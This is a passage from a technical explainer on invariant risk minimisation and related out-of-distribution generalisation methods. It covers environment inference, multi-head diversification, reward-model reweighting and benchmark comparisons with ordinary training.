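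At a Nash equilibrium of the game, no environment's risk would fall if only its own head changed. If sums and multiples of allowed heads are also allowed, as with linear functions, changing one head can turn the average of the heads into any allowed head. The heads are therefore in equilibrium only if their average is already optimal in every environment, which is the IRM constraint. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibrium predictors are exactly those that satisfy this constraint, so the game removes no candidates.

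The game's advantage is that training updates one environment's head at a time and works with nonlinear heads. With linear heads, it accepts the same extra rules as the scalar test. It also doesn't always have an equilibrium. If the representation in Example 1 keeps both inputs, one environment's update moves the average coefficient on X₂ to 0.909 and the other's moves it back to 0.952. As these updates repeat, the two heads' coefficients on X₂ move apart without limit.

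Another test of the same condition is calibration in every environment, meaning Eₑ[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every output a. Wald and colleagues prove that any invariant classifier can be calibrated by changing its output values, without increasing its squared error. They use calibration to choose between trained models, to correct a model's outputs after training, and as a penalty during training.

Calibration must hold for each output separately, so it excludes the extra rules that pass the scalar test, but a stable watermark still passes. For regression, Wald and colleagues also require the predicted variance to be correct. That would exclude the causal rule in Example 1, because no single variance is right in both environments.

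More recent total-variation versions of IRMv1 penalise the absolute size of the gradient instead of its square. With the scalar head, both penalties are zero for the same predictors, so the set of exact solutions is unchanged, although training may end at a different one.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) strengthens the penalty using synthetic shifts between environments, which can penalise small violations more heavily. But for a fixed predictor, the slope in the penalty is an average over the data. If it is zero in every training environment, it is also zero in any weighted combination of them, even with negative weights. This kind of extrapolation therefore cannot remove a wrong rule that passes the scalar test exactly.

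### Choosing the invariant predictor with the least information

The information bottleneck is the principle that a representation should keep only the information about the input that it needs to predict the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combine it with IRM:

minimise Σ hₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over every e in E_tr

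subject to an average training risk of at most r, and w optimal in every training environment given Φ

The entropy hₑ measures how unpredictable the output is in environment e. The training risk now has to stay within a limit, and entropy is the criterion for choosing among the predictors that meet it.

The method is mainly intended for problems where the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. This is common when people label images of animals, because they look at the animal and ignore the background. In the original Colored MNIST, the shape is only partially informative, because the colour depends on the noisy label and so adds information that the shape lacks.

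Fully informative features can make IRM's choice less clear in classification. Suppose the invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label always equals it, and a spurious feature agrees with it 90% of the time. Two possible classifiers are:

- predict 1 if the invariant feature is above 0.5
- predict 1 if the invariant feature plus half the spurious feature is above 0.75.

Both classifiers are always right as long as the features are 0 or 1. If risk is the error rate, both satisfy the IRM constraint, and changing how often the features agree never distinguishes them. But if the spurious feature is 10 in a new environment, the second classifier predicts 1 even when the right answer is 0.

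Entropy does distinguish the two classifiers. Before the threshold, the first classifier's score takes two values and has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while the second's takes four values and has an entropy of 1.02, so the method selects the first.

Low entropy alone would not be enough to exclude spurious features in other problems. If the label depends on two invariant features and some noise, a single spurious feature may predict the label better in training and have lower entropy than the two invariant features together. The invariance constraint is then needed to exclude the spurious feature.

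Ahuja and colleagues prove that their ideal objective finds the right classifier when the features are fully informative, without requiring a minimum number of environments. The theorem instead makes several assumptions about the data:

- A linear boundary divides the classes, apart from random label noise at a fixed rate, and the invariant features stay some distance away from it in training.
- Any values of the invariant features that occur in a new environment also occurred in training.
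- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise with mean zero.
- The risk limit r equals the rate of label noise.

Without the second assumption, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right classifier. Several boundaries can separate the training data equally well, and a new environment may contain examples on which they disagree. For regression with partially informative features, the combined method keeps IRM's guarantee, but it needs more than 2d suitably varied environments for d inputs.

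The rule this method selects depends on the loss limit r. In the two-bit model, r = 0.5 would admit the zero rule, and the method would choose it over the useful X₁ rule because its constant output has the lowest possible entropy. A strict limit can instead favour the wrong feature. The watermark-only and shape-only rules have the same entropy because each outputs two values equally often, but only the watermark rule meets a limit just below the shape rule's loss of 0.375.

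For training, Ahuja and colleagues add the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective, because variance puts an upper bound on entropy. Results on a synthetic classification problem with fully informative features were mixed:

| Method | Error with three environments | Error with six environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42% | 37% |
| IRMv1 | 45% | 46% |
| ERM with the bottleneck | 0% | 2% |
| IRMv1 with the bottleneck | 0% | 43% |

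In theory, both bottleneck methods should succeed, so the failure in the last row probably comes from the approximation or its tuning. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning could put more weight on the bottleneck when the combined method does poorly.

### When there are too few environments

Changing the objective doesn't necessarily reduce the number of environments needed. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems about IRM to several alternatives, including V-REx. They consider a Gaussian model with no more environments than spurious features, linearly independent spurious means and equal spurious variances. In this setting, they prove that a predictor that uses spurious features has a lower V-REx objective value than the intended one, whatever the penalty weight.

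For example, let two spurious features have means of (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other, with variance 1 in both. Their sum divided by √2 has mean 0.71 and variance 1 in each environment. Its relation to the label is the same in both, so it satisfies the criteria of IRM, equal risk, joint invariance, calibration, and Huh and Baidya. Adding it to an invariant feature of mean 0.5 and variance 1 raises accuracy from 69% to 81%. If the spurious means change to (−1, −1), accuracy falls to 19%.

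Another corollary concerns equal error rates, where different variances don't always help. In the earlier example, with means of (1, 0) and (0, 2) and variances of 1 and 2, a rule based on the first spurious feature plus 0.71 times the second is right 79% of the time in both environments. Its error rates are therefore equal, even though it uses no invariant feature. It is also more accurate than the intended rule, which is right 69% of the time.

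Like ISR-Cov, matching the full distribution of the features given the label uses the difference in variance, so two environments are enough here to exclude any feature with a spurious component. The table compares how many environments are enough in linear problems with d_s spurious features. Each guarantee also requires the environments to differ in a suitably general way.

| Condition | Sufficient number | With 20 spurious features | Assumptions |
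|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 2 | 22 | Gaussian features, independent given the label, with equal variances within each group |
| Calibration | 2d_s + 1 | 41 | Gaussian features, which may be correlated |
| Huh and Baidya | d_s + 1 | 21 | Fixed distributions of the label and invariant features, not necessarily Gaussian |
| Matching features given the label | 2 | 2 | As for IRM, with different spurious variances in the two environments |

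The low number in the last row depends on the invariant features having a fixed distribution given the label, which the IRM condition doesn't require. The calibration result is for classification, but Wald and colleagues prove a similar result for regression with d_c causes when the number of environments exceeds both d_c + 2 and d_s.

Equal risk, like IRM, can fail to exclude unintended nonlinear predictors. The predictor constructed by Rosenfeld and colleagues matches the intended one on all but a share p of the training data. Only that share can make its error rate differ between environments, so the variance of the error rates is at most p²/4. With 100 spurious features and the settings used earlier, this is less than 4 × 10⁻¹², so even a very heavily weighted penalty on the variance would hardly count against the predictor. The guarantees for calibration, the information bottleneck and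 Huh and Baidya's objective cover only linear predictors, so they don't exclude this construction either.

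## What extra information can identify the intended predictor?

No objective can distinguish between functions that agree on all the data it uses, so choosing between them requires more information. This information can come from better-chosen environments, unlabelled examples, a few extra labels or the reasoning behind an answer.

### Choosing what to split on

A random split adds no information, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting on an effect of the label is worse. Suppose we pool the two training environments of the two-bit model, so that the colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time, and then split the images by colour. When X₁ = 1, the expected label is 0.889 among images with X₂ = 1 and −0.308 among those with X₂ = −1, so the shape rule fails the invariance test. The representation that keeps both features passes, because no combination of shape and colour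 occurs in both environments and the test has nothing to compare. IRM then returns the ERM rule.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give two conditions for a variable that is safe and useful to split on:

- Once the intended features are known, the variable says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on the variable changes that feature's relation to the label.

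They prove that, under some further assumptions, their method selects the right features if and only if both conditions hold. Under the first condition, the extra information cannot be the label itself, an effect of the label, or a direct cause of the label that is missing from the inputs. The time and place of a photograph often satisfy this condition. A random split fails the second condition.

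In one experiment, Lin and colleagues predicted land cover from satellite data, training on regions outside Africa and testing on regions inside it. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy in Africa. Environments based on climate raised this to 62.5%, and environments based on location raised it to 66.1%. They attribute the smaller gain from climate to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

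### Which changes should the predictor withstand?

These conditions assume that someone knows which features are intended, which depends on the changes the predictor will face. Lopez-Paz discusses this problem using philosopher Robert Nozick's term "admissible transformations". Nozick defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, but the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which transformations are admissible.

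Whether an object's length counts as invariant, for example, depends on whether changes in the observer's speed are admissible. Length stays the same when someone turns the object or carries it across a room, but according to special relativity, an observer moving past at close to the speed of light measures a different length from an observer at rest beside the object. The space-time interval, which combines distance and time, is the same for both observers.

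A claim that a predictor is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies which changes the predictor is invariant to. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in social science. Nozick expected the list of admissible transformations and scientific knowledge to develop together, each correcting the other. For example, a medical classifier's failure at a new hospital could reveal a kind of variation missing from the training environments.

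Whether periods of time make suitable environments depends on the predictor's purpose. Lin and colleagues predicted house prices relative to other houses built in the same year, and used the year of construction to form environments. They trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.33 on the newer houses, compared with 0.48 for ERM. But Lopez-Paz warns against using periods of time as environments for a language model that keeps learning from its users, because the model would discard new patterns as unstable. He suggests using unrelated groups of users instead.

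### Inferring environments from pooled data

Many datasets don't record where each example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful environments from the mistakes of an ordinary network. They first train a reference model f with ERM and fix it. Each example i then gets a weight qᵢ(e), the probability of assigning it to environment e, which gives a weighted risk:

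Rₑ(f) = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(e)·ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over all N examples

The method adjusts the weights to maximize the reference model's IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or a similar method.

If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where this feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the pooled two-bit model, the colour then always matches the label in the first environment, which contains 85% of the images, and never matches it in the second. The shape still fails to match the label 25% of the time in both, so the shape rule satisfies the invariance condition.

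The contrast between the inferred environments is much stronger than the contrast between the original ones. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 68.4% with the inferred environments, 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, and 13.8% for ERM.

If the reference model uses the shape, the same procedure separates the images by whether the shape matches the label, which makes the shape look unstable and the colour stable. Creager and colleagues observed this when they reduced the label noise below 10%. The shape then predicted the label better than the colour did, so ERM learned the shape and did well, but the new method failed. The new method worked at every noise level when they gave it a hand-built reference model that used only the colour.

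The reference model must therefore rely on the spurious feature without memorising the exceptions. Many methods achieve this by stopping its training early, but finding the right moment takes validation data in which people have already labelled the environments. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by training two networks, each on a random half of the data:

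1. For each example, the network that did not train on it makes a prediction.
2. The method replaces the example's label with this prediction, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence. With two classes and a confidence of p, the probability is 2p − 1, so it is 0 at 50% confidence and 0.8 at 90%.
3. After training, examples whose original label both networks predict go into one environment, and all others go into the second.

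Suppose one network confidently classifies a picture of a cow on a beach as a camel. The other network then trains on that picture with the label "camel", which strengthens its reliance on the landscape. By the end of training, both networks should classify mainly by landscape, and the pictures whose landscape suggests the wrong animal should make up the second environment.

The researchers passed XRM's environments to group DRO, which applies robust optimisation to groups of examples. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.1% with XRM's environments, 86.5% with human annotations and 67.3% with neither. Across seven datasets, XRM's environments averaged 78.1% and human annotations 70.1%, but the whole advantage came from Colored MNIST. On the other six, XRM's environments averaged 79.5% and human annotations 80.1%.

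### Why pooled data are not enough

Both methods assume that the feature a network learns most readily is the spurious one. Pooled data cannot confirm this, as an example from Lin and colleagues shows. Two processes generate coloured digits, each in two equally large environments:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| First process | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
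| Second process | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

After pooling, the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time in both processes. Each combination of shape, colour and label also has the same frequency in both datasets. But the stable feature is the shape in the first process and the colour in the second. A method that uses only the pooled data cannot distinguish the processes, so whatever it learns will fail to generalise for at least one of them.

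Their Theorem 1 extends this to other problems. For any pooled distribution that includes spurious features related to the label, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested their method on this pair and on a second pair that swapped the accuracies of shape and colour. In the test environments, the unstable feature matched the label 10% of the time.

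| Pooled training data | Stable feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM did better when the stable feature was shape, which is harder to learn, and ERM did better when it was colour. Someone with only the pooled data would not know which method to use. With the true environments, IRM worked on both versions of the first pair, reaching 66.4% and 84.7% in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

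Their own method uses less information than a full set of environment labels. It needs only an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation, and learns how to split the data by it:

R(w∘Φ) + λ Σ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)], summing over the inferred environments k

R is the overall training loss, and the bracket measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if it had its own head, wₖ. Φ and the shared head w are trained to minimise the whole expression, while the split and the separate heads are trained to maximise the penalty.

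How well this works depends on the auxiliary variables. In one experiment, networks had to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. The method did not receive gender labels, but could split the data by other attributes, such as youth or eyeglasses. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as for ERM, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

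Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend this approach by learning the penalty weight during training. Their version did better than one with a fixed weight in most of their experiments. But if a spurious feature looks stable in every available split, the penalty for using it is zero, so changing the weight has no effect.

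### Training several candidates and choosing between them

Another approach accepts that the training data leave several functions open. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with several heads that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled inputs from the new environment. A few labels then determine which head to keep. The training loss is

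Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ D(fᵢ)

where the sums run over the heads or, in the middle term, over pairs of them. L is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. D measures how far the share of each label among a head's predictions is from the expected share, to discourage heads that give every input the same label.

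The loss rewards independence rather than maximum disagreement because two heads could disagree on every unlabelled image while using the same feature, if one reversed the other's predictions. Mutual information penalises such a pair as heavily as two heads that always agree.

The second stage asks for labels on the inputs where the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. This can settle an exact tie like the one between the shape and a watermark that copies it in training. If the label still differs from the shape 25% of the time, each label on an image where the two features disagree has a 75% chance of favouring the shape rule. A majority of five such labels favours the shape rule about 90% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 98%.

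Lee, Yao and Finn removed all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training data, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird and background. Their method, using two heads and 16 labels, was right 82.4% of the time on the worst combination. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Using the labels to choose between those two networks raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognise the birds.

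Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the candidates one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM network. The second also has to fit the labelled data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs:

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same label. The penalty is 1.71 when both are 0.9 and falls to 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1 instead.

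They prove that this works in a simple case where shape and colour both match the label perfectly in training. If the first network predicts from colour, and the unlabelled data contain all the shape-colour combinations missing from training equally often, the best second network predicts from shape.

In an experiment with ten digits, each with its own colour in training, the method raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. The unlabelled images did not have to show the same digits as the test. When the task involved only the digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled images showed 5 to 9, accuracy still rose from 27.1% to 90.1%.

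### When no candidate is the intended function

The second stage can choose only from the candidates the first stage produces. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines when the intended function is likely to be missing from those candidates, assuming that the second stage always picks the best one.

How well these methods work depends on the composition of the unlabelled data. If the background matches the animal in half of the unlabelled pictures, a classifier that recognises the animal agrees half the time with one that uses the background. This suits the method of Lee, Yao and Finn, because the two sets of predictions are independent. The method of Pagliardini and colleagues penalises every agreement, so it pushes the second network away from recognising the animal and towards predicting the opposite of what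 the background indicates. It works best when the background never matches the animal in the unlabelled data. In experiments with joined pairs of images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from a method's best case.

The type of network and its earlier training also had a large effect. The second-best choice scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best, and no single choice was best on both datasets tested.

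Training more candidates did not help one method on the modified Waterbirds data, where its accuracy stayed at 57.1% as the number of candidates rose from two to five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for n unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 candidates of which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. With 16 inputs, there can be 31 such candidates, all no better than guessing. Diversity helps only if the network already tends to learn functions that make sense for the task.

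Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way to miss the intended function. If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second network can satisfy the objective by telling the two sets apart and changing its answers only on the unlabelled images, without learning a new feature for the task.

### Adapting reward models with a few labels

The same idea applies to language models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them, but people disagree, so preferences pooled from many users can support several interpretations. Lee, Williams and colleagues train a reward model with many heads, then weight the heads using one to five labelled comparisons from a particular user (*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, 2024). The weight of head k is proportional to exp(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is its total loss on those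 comparisons. If the loss counts mistakes, a head with no mistakes gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three.

This raised accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. Adding 100 heads increased the size of a two-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. Unlike the earlier methods, this one has no term that forces the heads to differ. Their differences come from random components that stay fixed during training.

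Another experiment shows the limits of reweighting. Averaging all the heads equally predicted which answers people judged more harmless with 50.9% accuracy. Reweighting the heads raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on such judgements reached 73.3%. However, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on helpfulness judgements to 32.1%, compared with 64.2% after reweighting. The researchers note that reweighting cannot recover a preference that no combination of the heads represents.

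### Using the reasoning behind an answer

When predictors give the same answers, labels can't distinguish them, but information about how they reach those answers can. Lee, Yao and Finn demonstrated this with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, the digit always matched the vehicle. They highlighted the parts of an image that influenced each prediction and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training image, without any labels from the new environment.

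Language models can write out their intermediate steps, which can reveal a shortcut even when the answer is right. Lopez-Paz contrasts a classifier that outputs only "waterbird" with a language model that writes that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water behind it.

People can also supervise a model's intermediate steps directly. Lopez-Paz cites work by Ahuja and Mansouri showing that, under suitable conditions, training on written-out reasoning reduces the number of functions that fit the training data and improves generalisation. For example, requiring the correct carries in binary addition excludes any function that reaches the right sum through incorrect carries, but not a network that has memorised both the carries and the sums.

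Lopez-Paz also proposes a way to look for invariance when a language model answers a question. The context of the question plays the role of the environment:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question, with its reasoning, in each of these contexts.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

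For a list of symptoms, the contexts might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples several answers to the same question in a single context and takes a majority vote. The new procedure can return an answer that is unlikely in every context, as long as it expresses what the answers from different contexts have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

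This restores something like the intersection step of invariant causal prediction, which IRM omits. It has a similar drawback, because intersecting the answers from too many contexts may leave nothing useful.

Lopez-Paz presents the procedure as a sketch, without experiments, and points out two weaknesses. The contexts all come from one model, so they are not independent sources. Varying them can reveal answers that depend on how someone frames the question, but not an error repeated throughout the training corpus. Detecting such an error would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

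The other weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model could describe the bird's beak and feathers while its answer still depended on the water, and comparing such explanations across contexts would not reveal the shortcut.

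## Does invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in experiments?

IRM has usually done no better than well-tuned ERM on benchmarks that combine data from different real sources, but it has often done much better than ERM in experiments where researchers built the environments around a known shortcut.

### Natural differences between sources

Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), ran the first large comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They introduced DomainBed, a set of tools for testing methods on environments not used in training. They compared nine methods on seven image collections, including Colored MNIST, the camera-trap pictures described earlier, and PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

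In each experiment, the researchers trained on all the environments but one and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and left-out environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For the datasets not based on MNIST, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

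When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. Most of the difference came from one collection, DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. IRM was slightly ahead on two others. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. Their ERM also outperformed all earlier published results, which they attribute to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning.

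Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as a move to a new hospital. They tuned IRM's penalty on validation data from environments in neither the training nor the test data. Even with this help, IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where they tried it. Six of the nine are shown here, and higher scores are better.

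| Task | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals at new camera traps | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Detecting tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Classifying cell images from new batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Classifying land use in later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Completing code in new repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 |

Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The tumour scores, for example, had standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.1 points. IRM clearly beat ordinary training only on toxic comments, and its penalty probably contributed little to that result. Koh and colleagues attribute it to their implementation, which gave the model more examples from minority groups.

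### Choosing a model without test data

Practitioners normally choose settings, such as the penalty weight λ, using held-out data from the distribution they expect to face. IRM is meant for environments that nobody has sampled, so no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem, which requires assumptions about how the new environment relates to the old ones. They consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

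They compared three ways of choosing:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, all collections | IRM, all collections | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

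(The Colored MNIST figures are averages over every choice of hidden environment, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% from the original experiment.)

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers could look at the test environment. They don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they allowed themselves only one look per combination of settings.

The two-bit model shows why the other two approaches do poorly. On held-out data from the original training environments, the colour rule is right more often than the shape rule, so it has the higher validation accuracy. Leaving out one environment doesn't help either. With only two training environments, each trial trains on one, so IRM has no environments to compare, and colour still predicts well in the one left out.

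Validation on unfamiliar environments can work better when a dataset has many environments. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, it gave test scores at least as good as those from validation on familiar environments. They suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference from DomainBed. Their wildlife dataset has 323 cameras, whereas DomainBed's collections tend to have a few environments that can differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs.

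Another option is to measure invariance directly. In *CRIC*, Tang and Liu (2024) reweight the examples from one training environment to resemble those from another, then check whether the average predictions agree. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and ERM scores 1 by definition. But a representation that discards all its input also scores 0, so Tang and Liu advise balancing the score against predictive performance. Someone without test data would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

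### Newer benchmarks and pretrained models

Some recent papers on image classification seem to reprint older results rather than run IRM again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) give identical PACS scores, 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still credits DomainBed's finding about ERM with making researchers focus on rigorous evaluation.

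Some of the old tests have also become too easy for any method to show much advantage. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% on PACS from a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's features and a description of each image's style.

A newer result on Colored MNIST favours IRM, but the improvement may come from the data and not from the penalty. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), IRM's test accuracy was 66.8% when the colour was wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, and 72.2% when it was wrong 20% and 80% of the time. The paper compares both with 17.1% for ERM, the same figure as in the original experiment. But if the two environments in the second pair are the same size, the colour is wrong half the time in the pooled data, so it would not help ERM predict the label.

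In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on text. They combined documents from two sources, such as clinical notes from different places, and made the positive label about four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data. They reversed this in the test data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one with the best validation accuracy on the worst-performing group, and ran it with five random seeds. The table gives test accuracy on the worst-performing group.

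| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

IRM's small lead over ERM was within the variation between runs. Downsampling, which discards examples until the label is equally common in both sources, did better on all three datasets. Like IRM, it requires a record of which source each example came from.

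IRM's result may be weak because its ideal constraint doesn't rule out the shortcut that fails in the test. If each source is an environment and the text reveals its source, the head can learn a different share of positive labels for each source and still satisfy the constraint, as with the country name printed on every photograph. This explanation is inferred from the theory, since the benchmark doesn't measure what the IRM models learned.

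IRM's largest gains over ERM have come from tests that completely reverse a shortcut. These gains are exceptions to the conclusion *Moment Alignment* (2025) draws from the research, that IRM improves on ERM only when the test environments are similar enough to the training ones.

### From artificial to natural bias

Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), studied what happens as such tests become more realistic. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts for this task, such as predicting a contradiction when the second sentence contains "not", because such pairs are more likely to be contradictions in the training data.

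The first experiment used a toy version in which each sentence was a single letter. An extra letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the intended rule was right only 75% of the time because of label noise. In the test, where the extra letter was always misleading, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

The next experiment fine-tuned BERT on real sentences. An artificial marker before the second sentence agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers. IRM recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Less accuracy was lost than in the toy version because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did.

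Natural biases were even harder to test because the researchers could not insert or remove them. They trained a model on only the second sentence of each example, then sorted the examples by whether the model's confident predictions were correct. They used these groups to build environments where the bias predicted the correct label 70% or 90% of the time.

| Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
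| Bias points to the right label | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| No clear bias | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bias points to a wrong label | 62.6% | 65.1% |

IRM gained 2.5 points where the bias was misleading but lost 6 points where it was helpful. Human annotators disagreed more about the misleading examples, so part of the remaining gap may exist because those examples are harder. With another bias, based on how many words the two sentences share, the gain was 1.5 points, well within the variation between runs. IRM did no better than ERM on one benchmark designed to expose shortcuts, and worse on another.

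Dranker and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. With natural biases, IRM tended to beat ERM only when the bias was strong and affected many examples, and the training set was large. Some runs on smaller datasets fell to near-chance accuracy. This failure is visible in the training data, so a practitioner could discard those runs without seeing the test environment.

### Shortcuts of three kinds

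IRM did much better in a recent study with a simpler model. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear head on those numbers. ERM and IRMv1 therefore adjusted the same weights.

They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB film descriptions (thriller or romance). In each, they created a shortcut in three ways:

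- **Label-generated:** the label determines a word that the researchers insert throughout the text, such as "moon" or "sun". The word matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias:** the researchers insert nothing but choose which texts to include, so that an existing feature, such as length or star rating, matches the label 70% or 90% of the time.

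The test environment reversed each shortcut completely. Each cell gives the test accuracy of ERM, then IRM.

| Shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% and 67.2% | 41.7% and 79.8% | 14.7% and 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% and 63.8% | 24.4% and 69.9% | 62.2% and 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% and 72.1% | 75.6% and 83.6% | 20.9% and 70.1% |

IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data from the training distribution, where the shortcuts still worked, it was behind by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

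Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 based on its accuracy in the reversed environment, so these results, like those of the original Colored MNIST experiment, benefited from information that a practitioner wouldn't have. The exact value of λ often made little difference. For example, with the label-generated shortcut on Amazon and 20% label noise, every λ they tried between 50 and 125 gave 63% to 68% accuracy, compared with 11% for ERM.

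The confounding results are less certain. In the detailed results of the search for λ, ERM beats IRM in every confounding experiment, for example by 81.4% to 77.0% on AG News with λ = 100 and 20% label noise. This contradicts the main results and the paper's statement that IRM always did better, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Label noise also affects the comparison, because it makes the shortcut more predictive of the label than the text is. The next table shows accuracy with the label-generated shortcut reversed and λ = 100.

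| Dataset | Label noise | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| AG News | 25% | 30.9% | 80.5% |
| Amazon | 0% | 41.2% | 67.6% |
| Amazon | 25% | 6.1% | 67.2% |

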